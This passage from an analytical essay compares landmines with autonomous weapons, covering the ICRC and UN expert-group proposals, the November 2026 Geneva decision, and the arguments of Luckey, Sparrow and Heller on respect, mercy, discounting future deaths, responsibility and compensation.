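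Austin's case depends on Ukraine using American mines in place of homemade ones. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine received American mines in November and December 2024, and that public evidence since then suggests it is still making its own, including some for drones to lay. Ukraine might have made more without the American supply, but the transfer does not appear to have ended its own production.

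American policy has changed repeatedly. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed commanders to use anti-personnel mines anywhere if the mines had a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. In 2022 President Biden limited their use to the defence of South Korea. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted that limit. The United States still belongs to the 1996 protocol, so its scattered mines must meet the 30-day and 120-day limits. Throughout, American governments have mostly preferred limiting how long mines last to banning them because of how they are triggered.

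### Proposed limits on autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants the rules on autonomous weapons to combine bans with restrictions. In its 2021 position (ICRC, 2022), it proposed limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them. The March 2026 version (ICRC, 2026) adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". The ICRC also calls for bans on weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict, and on weapons designed or used to target people.

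The ICRC gives the example of limiting autonomous weapons to types of target that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A civilian truck carrying ammunition is a military objective only because of its use, so an autonomous weapon could not target it. If investigators are right that the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia were looking for propane tanks, those drones would break this rule however well they recognised their targets. The drawback is that an army could not use autonomous weapons against the civilian vehicles that both sides in Ukraine now use for supply and assaults.

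The ICRC's ban on targeting people resembles the 1997 treaty, which also forbids a kind of trigger no matter how briefly the weapon is active, and it meets a similar objection. In Wood's imagined attack on a command centre, the ban would forbid the small drone but leave the deadlier bomb subject only to the ordinary rules. A defender of the ban could reply, as campaigners did about timers, that rules have to cover all the ways armies will use a weapon, not just the best case.

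The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) took a similar approach to everything except people. It listed measures that correspond closely to the quantities in the harm calculations.

| What determines the harm | Measure in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| False engagement rate | Limits on types of target, and use only against military objects |
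| Encounter rate | Limits on area, and a defined perimeter |
| Active time | Limits on duration, and timely deactivation or a built-in way to end the danger |
| Errors shared by a whole fleet | Limits on the number of attacks a system can make by itself |

The draft also provided that a system should not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. That would keep the tested error rate relevant, since the system would still be running the software that engineers had tested.

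The proposed limit on duration contained no figures, so it could mean an hour or a month. Earlier mine treaties were specific: the 1907 convention set a limit of one hour and the 1996 protocol set 30 days. A single limit for all autonomous weapons would be hard to choose, because a ship's defensive gun can stay active for weeks on the open sea with little risk to civilians, while a drone over a market can do great harm in ten minutes. Governments could still set different limits for different weapons, as they did for scattered and hand-laid mines.

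The measures were also weaker than those for cluster munitions. States "should" take them, and a system could have either a means of deactivating it in time or one built-in mechanism, whereas the 2008 convention requires two mechanisms together. With only one mechanism, a drone that crashed with a broken timer could remain dangerous for years. Limiting how long each system operates would also not limit total flying time, so an army could still fly 720 one-hour missions.

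### What the experts agreed, and what they dropped

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without a human operator intervening. Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" may make the definition too broad. A component in a network of sensors and software might count as part of an autonomous weapon only because it could feed data to one, and governments might then have to review its legality as if it were a weapon.

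According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair also recorded that the group understood a "specific group of targets" to mean one that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If the planners give the system only a category and it picks the objects within that category, the system remains within the definition. A drone sent after a known tank company could therefore fall outside the definition, while one sent to attack any tank in a district would fall within it. The second drone poses a greater risk because it is more likely to encounter a tractor far from any enemy.

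Some provisions were dropped in the last week. In an earlier session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explained why he had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The strong rules on production and stocks in the 1997 and 2008 treaties led members to destroy many munitions before anyone could fire them.

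Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. At a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Human Rights Watch thought the report understated the progress but gave governments enough to start negotiating a treaty.

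### The decision of 21 November 2026

Member governments of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

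Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to draft a text a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said governments were "pushing the can down the road". The agreement goes further than the expert group's earlier mandate, which was to formulate elements without deciding what kind of instrument they were for. But the kind of instrument is still undecided, and Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

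The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any of them can block a binding text in 2028. Governments that wanted stronger rules on mines and cluster munitions left this forum and wrote their own treaties. The roughly 100 countries could do the same for autonomous weapons, but the main producers would probably not join, just as the United States, Russia and Israel did not join either of the earlier bans.

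The ICRC still cites those bans as proof that treaties work, and in an August 2026 paper it also points to the protocol on blinding lasers, which governments agreed before armies had used the weapons widely (ICRC, 2026). Drones are a harder case because both armies in Ukraine already depend on them and are testing versions that select their own targets. A treaty that the main producers did not join would also face the pressure that led five countries near Russia to give up mine rules they had followed for years. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Chair of the expert talks, said the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement would realistically not be met. Al-Monitor (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that the talks were taking place as the five countries were leaving the mine treaty.

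## Whether being chosen by a machine or left to chance is the greater wrong

Diplomats drafting rules for autonomous weapons will have to answer an argument from Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril. Some critics hold that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* reports that Luckey, speaking at Pepperdine University in October 2024, asked what moral high ground they see in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* reports that he made the same point in a question session after a TED talk. In Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, he calls it "an abdication of responsibility" to refuse technology that could lead to better results.

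Luckey is comparing outcomes, and the earlier calculations partly support him. A trigger that spared 99% of civilians cut the victims of the invented permanent minefield from 422 to seven. But many people object to a machine choosing whom to kill, or to soldiers leaving behind a danger that nobody controls, whatever the number of victims.

### What follows from the school bus

Suppose an army is certain to bury anti-vehicle mines beside a road and must choose between two types. One is a pressure mine that explodes under any heavy vehicle, and the other lets buses pass and fires at tanks. If the number, reach and lifespan of the mines would be the same either way, the army should bury the type that lets buses pass. The 1997 mine ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so a ban on weapons that select their own targets would forbid the better mine and leave the worse one lawful, unless it also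 covered pressure mines. The ICRC's proposal largely avoids this problem, since it would still let armies use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature.

The better mine may still be unacceptable. A driver who passes a school at 100 kilometres an hour is less dangerous than one who passes at 150, but both are driving too fast. Luckey's opponents do not have to defend the cruder mine either. Human Rights Watch, for example, campaigns against both anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons.

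The army has other options. A soldier can watch the road and set off a charge when a tank arrives, or a crew can aim a missile at a particular tank, and either can let the bus pass. These methods have drawbacks, since the soldier has to stay near the road and the missile crew has to find the tank. Luckey's other example at Pepperdine is better on this point. He argued that armies without autonomous weapons would have to use larger bombs, which would do more harm to bystanders, because enemy jamming would defeat their more precise weapons. If jamming rules out every precise weapon that a person aims, the army has to choose between autonomous weapons and larger bombs, as he claims.

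Luckey sells such weapons and told the Pepperdine audience that he was "a propagandist" who would "twist the truth". That is a good reason to check whether the alternatives he describes are the real ones, but it does not refute the comparison.

His argument works best against critics who complain only that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this complaint helped to stigmatise mines and cluster munitions, but implies that autonomous weapons become acceptable once they can tell the difference. They would rather base the case for a ban on human dignity, an objection that better sensors would not remove.

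### Sparrow on respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow based an argument of this kind in 2016 on Thomas Nagel's 1972 claim that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* defends the same idea against the reply that a robot's missile kills no more horribly than a pilot's. On this view, the manner of death is irrelevant because respect is something moral agents owe one another.

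Sparrow holds that a soldier who asks whether the person in his sights is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. When a machine picks the target, nobody asks that question about that person, and in a sense nobody has decided that he should die.

Sparrow does not think this is decisive, because the robot may be only a tool of the officer who launches it. The officer doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow adds that mines, too, kill whoever happens to set them off.

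Sparrow therefore puts more weight on what an attack expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill. He concludes that launching such a weapon expresses disrespect by standards most people share, and that governments should ban autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. He concedes that an argument from convention is weaker than many critics of these weapons would like.

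That concession matters because conventions change. People might get used to autonomous weapons, as they got used to bombing from aircraft, and on Sparrow's account the wrong would then shrink. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distrusts revulsion as a guide, since people can be disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by serious wrongs.

### Whether the mine is worse or only careless

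A pressure mine is a hard test for an argument about respect because no one chooses its victim. The soldier chooses a patch of ground, and the victim sets off the mine by stepping on it. With a drone, one can at least debate whether the officer or the software chose the victim. But if respect requires someone to consider whether this particular person may be attacked, the mine fails that requirement as completely as the drone does.

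Armin Krishnan, whom Heller quotes, finds killer robots scarier than mines because of their "ability to make life and death decisions in place of a human". Heller replies that robots decide nothing, and that the people who set their targeting rules make the decision to kill. He notes that navies used such weapons for decades without much ethical objection. During the Cold War, for example, a deep-water mine called CAPTOR distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired a torpedo at any Soviet one in range.

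In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) answer that writing a rule in advance is not the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment. They also think the CAPTOR mine is a poor comparison, because newer systems will search for targets using much broader criteria.

The pressure mine is no better than the autonomous drone, whether or not setting a weapon's rule counts as deciding whom it hits. If it does, the soldier who lays a mine has decided to hit whoever steps on it, including children. If it doesn't, nobody decides whom either weapon hits. The drone's commander has at least chosen a rule meant to pick out soldiers.

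A soldier who buries an unmarked mine on a footpath is reckless rather than careless. He probably doesn't want to hurt a child, but he knows that people use the path and that the mine will explode under almost any adult. By Sparrow's own test of what an act expresses, leaving the mine there shows a willingness to let almost anyone be the victim.

Marking a minefield makes a moral difference because it treats passers-by as people who can understand a warning and act on it. In a later reply to critics, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow notes that armies can use anti-personnel mines to defend fixed installations, in marked places fenced off from civilians. He gives this as a reason to consider where and how an army uses a weapon before judging it.

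Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and weapons that most people accept. If an army may send soldiers, they wrote, and robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending robots is consistent with respect. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons can offend against human dignity but finds that other weapons do too. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes a similar point. Supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity.

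The same difficulty arises for Leveringhaus's own argument, which concerns the power to refuse. A soldier with an enemy in his sights may decide not to shoot, even when he has the right to. Heller discusses a case from the battle of Anzio in the Second World War, in which British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day and scared him off instead of killing him. Their sergeant was angry because the German could now report where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, since a soldier spared today may kill tomorrow. Leveringhaus thinks something is still lost when nobody can show mercy, though he accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss.

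Mines and autonomous drones both remove the chance to show mercy at the last moment. A soldier who watches the target and sets off a charge by hand still has that chance. Arguments from respect and mercy therefore count against both weapons, and they support keeping a person at the trigger more strongly than they support choosing a mine over a drone.

### Whether soldiers would judge any better

These arguments depend on the person at the trigger using the opportunity well. Heller doubts this and expects machines to eventually follow the law of war better than stressed and biased soldiers do.

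Heller clarified his standard in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Under this standard, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers there, and the government that wants to use it must show that it would. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close urban combat.

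Schwarz and Renic object to Heller's evidence. To show that machines can recognise objects as well as people can, he cited a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy on photographs of consumer goods. For spotting weapons, he relied on a company's promotional video about a scanner for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day outperform soldiers morally "an article of faith". They also describe operators who already use software that proposes targets, and who approve as many as 80 an hour. A person who approves a target every 45 seconds is not using the judgement that critics value, but this is also evidence against relying on human approval as a safeguard.

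Bo (2025) also argues, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, that good statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking, so it is hard to show that a machine does better. Heller calls this problem legitimate, but answers that psychologists have studied how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, and that there are extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Bo doubts that tests can predict how software will behave in new circumstances. Heller replies that training soldiers has the same limit, that no exercise can make a soldier truly fear for his life, and that an army can put software through far more simulated battles than a soldier could fight.

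Heller's prediction seems plausible for ships and aircraft, which have distinctive shapes and signals. But nobody has yet shown that a weapon meets his standard on a crowded road, so by his own rule an army should not use one there.

Heller's standard is also harder to meet than Luckey's, because Luckey compares an intelligent mine with an ordinary one, while Heller would compare it with soldiers in the same place. A mine that mistakes one bus in 100 for a tank is far better than a pressure mine, but soldiers watching the road through binoculars might never make that mistake.

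Sparrow would set the standard for protecting civilians higher still. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten soldiers can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. He argues that we can reasonably demand that soldiers never attack civilians deliberately or carelessly, because they are free not to, even though they often fail to meet that demand. Heller replies that a dead civilian gains nothing from having had a more blameworthy killer. Both points have force, but Sparrow's concerns what an army owes each civilian, while Heller's concerns which of two imperfect methods it should choose.

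### Harm after the reason has gone

A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank usually does so during the war, and its commander can point to a military purpose, even if the weapon served it badly. When a mine kills a farmer fifteen years after the war, that purpose is long gone. An article in the Jesuit magazine America calls mines and similar weapons "weapons of long-term destruction" and notes that some of their victims were born after the soldiers went home.

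When a mine kills a farmer years after it was laid, the death is hard to justify because it was unnecessary. Closing a road for 30 days does not require a mine that works for 20 years. The delay alone does not make the death pointless, because if the minefield stopped an invasion, the death was part of the harm done in stopping it.

Cavanaugh (2010), in *Temporal Indiscriminateness*, makes a related argument about cluster munitions. To respect civilians' immunity, he argues, an army must not only avoid aiming at them but also aim adequately at combatants, which includes hitting combatants at the right time. Cluster munitions fail this requirement because so many submunitions don't explode when they should, and civilians suffer serious harm that the army could have avoided. Cavanaugh therefore treats lasting danger as a kind of bad aim. The same standard would count against a drone that keeps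 searching a district after the enemy has left.

Mines stay dangerous even if the commander who ordered them laid regrets it the next morning or welcomes a peace treaty. Leveringhaus worries that autonomous weapons could become a similar "deadly legacy". His example is an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas that nobody can contact after the war, and that may stay far readier for combat than an old mine.

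### Whether a death in twenty years counts the same

In the hypothetical minefield, about 75 of the 422 victims are harmed more than 20 years after the army laid the mines. Any of those 75 who are under 20 had not been born when the mines were laid. A commander might think such distant deaths matter less, and economists routinely give less weight to future costs.

The most familiar reason for giving less weight to future victims concerns money. A government that invests £55 at 3% interest will have about £100 in 20 years, so a bill due then is easier to pay than the same bill today. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a farmer losing a leg. Future people may also be richer and live longer, which could make their losses less urgent than those of poor people now. This reason is weak for people who live beside a minefield, since mines keep them poor. People also tend to care more about those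 close to them. This explains why governments neglect later victims, though a country that mines its own land endangers its own citizens' grandchildren.

Uncertainty is a better reason to give a later death less weight, because deminers may clear the field first, but the estimate of 422 already accounts for that chance.

Apart from those reasons, the only ground for discounting future deaths is a preference for the present simply because it is the present. Someone in 1926 who discounted at 3% a year would have counted a death in 2026 as about a nineteenth of a death in his own time. Few people alive now would accept that valuation, and the future victims of a mine laid today would have as much reason to reject it.

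Even for someone who accepts discounting, the effect on the minefield is modest.

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a death in 20 years | The minefield's 422 victims count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 422 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 378 |
| 3% | 0.55 | 314 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 270 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 201 |

A commander would have to count a death one year from now as less than a tenth of a death today to bring the 422 mine victims down to the 14.4 expected from the drone flights. The number of people who ever step on the mines matters far more than the discount rate. If only 1% of the mines ever hit anyone, the total is 10 victims before any discounting.

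The non-identity problem gives philosophers a different reason for doubt. A war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a girl who grows up after it would probably never have existed without it. That makes it hard to claim that the war made her worse off. McMahan (2021), in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that our reasons not to cause climate change a century from now have nothing to do with the rights of the people who will live then. He also thinks these reasons are weaker than many people assume.

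This does little to excuse the minefield. Most of its victims were already alive when the army laid it. Even a girl born later who steps on a mine at 16 is worse off than if someone had cleared it when she was 15. Whatever the army owed her before she existed, those who could clear the field have a duty to her once she lives beside it.

There is still good reason to deal with immediate danger first. An army can save a family under a circling drone only by acting now, but it can save next year's farmers by clearing the field before they return. This is a reason to act in that order, and it assumes that someone will clear the field.

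### Staying away from a mine and from a drone

A mine stays where soldiers put it, unless a flood or landslide moves it. Tetradian's blog post *Landmines on legs* (2015) asks readers to imagine a landmine with legs, wheels or wings. A map of where soldiers left it would soon be useless. People can learn to avoid a minefield, as the fenced minefields in the Falklands showed, but they can't avoid a weapon that moves around and searches for them.

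The difference lies partly in what people can know about the danger. A villager who knows where the mines are knows how to avoid them. A person under an autonomous drone may not know what would make it attack. In Wood's example, a drone shoots a cleaner because her broom resembles a rifle, and she has no way of knowing that a broom is dangerous. Leveringhaus imagines a worse case, in which a robot sees one child throw a rock and learns to treat children in general as threats. No sign could warn people about such a rule, because nobody wrote it and even the weapon's users may not know it.

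Errors in selection may also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. Heller reports Bo's concern that bias is almost inevitable in target-selection software because people choose and label its training data. If the examples of fighters were mostly young men in a certain style of dress, young civilians who dressed that way would run most of the risk. Heller replies that soldiers are biased too. Mines have no biases, but their victims are not a random sample either, since the poorest farmers may have no land to use except mined land.

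In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) object to systematic killing as such, which they associate with some of the darkest episodes in history. A drone fleet that attacks every target matching a profile comes closer to systematic killing than a minefield does. People near the front in Ukraine have described feeling hunted by drones, though most of those drones had human pilots. Being hunted seems to be a harm in itself, even for people the drones never hit.

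Mines can harm even people who avoid them. A farmer who stays off a mined field loses the crop, and officials may blame him if he goes back because he is hungry. Many minefields have no signs, and small children can't read the signs that exist. An unmarked mine is harder to avoid than a noisy drone that leaves after an hour, so in practice being avoidable counts in favour of mines only if the army has marked them and someone maintains the markings.

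Armies could also make drones easier to avoid by announcing where and when the drones will search and telling residents what to do, as navies have had to do for some minefields since 1907. The enemy would hear the announcement too, so an army might do this only where it wants to keep people out and does not need surprise.

### Who answers for the harm

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a responsibility gap. If a drone kills civilians in a way nobody could foresee, it may be wrong to blame the officer who launched it or the engineers who built it, and punishing the drone makes no sense. Some argue that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it.

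Leveringhaus thinks this lets the people who launch such weapons off too easily. They know the drone may do something unexpected, and they choose to expose others to that risk. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that in almost all cases some person is clearly responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon.

Heller admits that real gaps will occur in criminal law but argues that such gaps already exist. For example, a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime. He also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for army uniforms and kills a group of police officers. The commander may not have known about the problem, but a programmer who discovered it while testing the software and said nothing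 could be guilty of aiding a war crime.

A company that sells a mine on the promise that it will not attack school buses should answer for that promise. If the company's tests showed that the mine often failed to recognize yellow buses in snow and the company told nobody, it would bear most of the blame for a destroyed bus. If it did tell the army, most of the blame would pass to the commander who used the mine in winter. The maker of a pressure mine makes no such promise, and both maker and buyer know that the mine will go off under anyone, so neither can claim surprise.

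Moral responsibility for a mine is therefore easier to describe than for a drone, but harder to assign to a particular person. A conscript who buried a mine on orders and recorded its position bears less blame than the commander who chose the place or the minister who bought mines without timers. Thirty years later, nobody may know who laid it or which army it came from. A drone can leave better evidence. The computer in the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia still held a list of the targets its makers had programmed it to attack. An autonomous weapon without such a record would not have this advantage.

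Victims need compensation as well as someone to blame. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that even a just army owes compensation to civilians it harms, including those whose injuries were proportionate. Those who authorised or caused the harm and benefited from it have to pay, even when an unjust aggressor started the war and refuses to pay. On this view, Ukraine would owe compensation to a farmer hurt by a lawful Ukrainian minefield, even though it would have needed no minefield without Russia's invasion.

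A state can compensate victims without settling who is to blame. Leveringhaus cites Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, although he had acted against orders. It could do the same for the victims of a software error that was nobody's fault.

The state that pays to clear mines and cluster munitions is often not the one that used them. Britain cleared Argentina's mines from the Falklands, and Syria's new government has to deal with devices that it blames on the old one. Cambodia still has about 650 square kilometres contaminated with cluster munition remnants, according to Common Dreams, decades after the American bombing. The government that controls the land is usually best placed to clear it, since it can send deminers and fence the fields, but that does not make it fair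 for that government to pay the whole bill.

Compensating people for every loss in a war could cripple a country that is trying to rebuild, and taxpayers who opposed the war would pay alongside those who supported it. Arguing over old wrongs might also revive the conflict. These objections are weaker against compensation for mines, because the army knew in advance that its mines would go on causing harm after the fighting.

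An army could meet part of this debt when it lays the mines by handing over its maps and setting aside money for clearance and medical care. Discounting is legitimate here because the money can earn interest until someone needs it. Armies that use autonomous weapons could pay into a similar fund, although most of their victims would need the money immediately.
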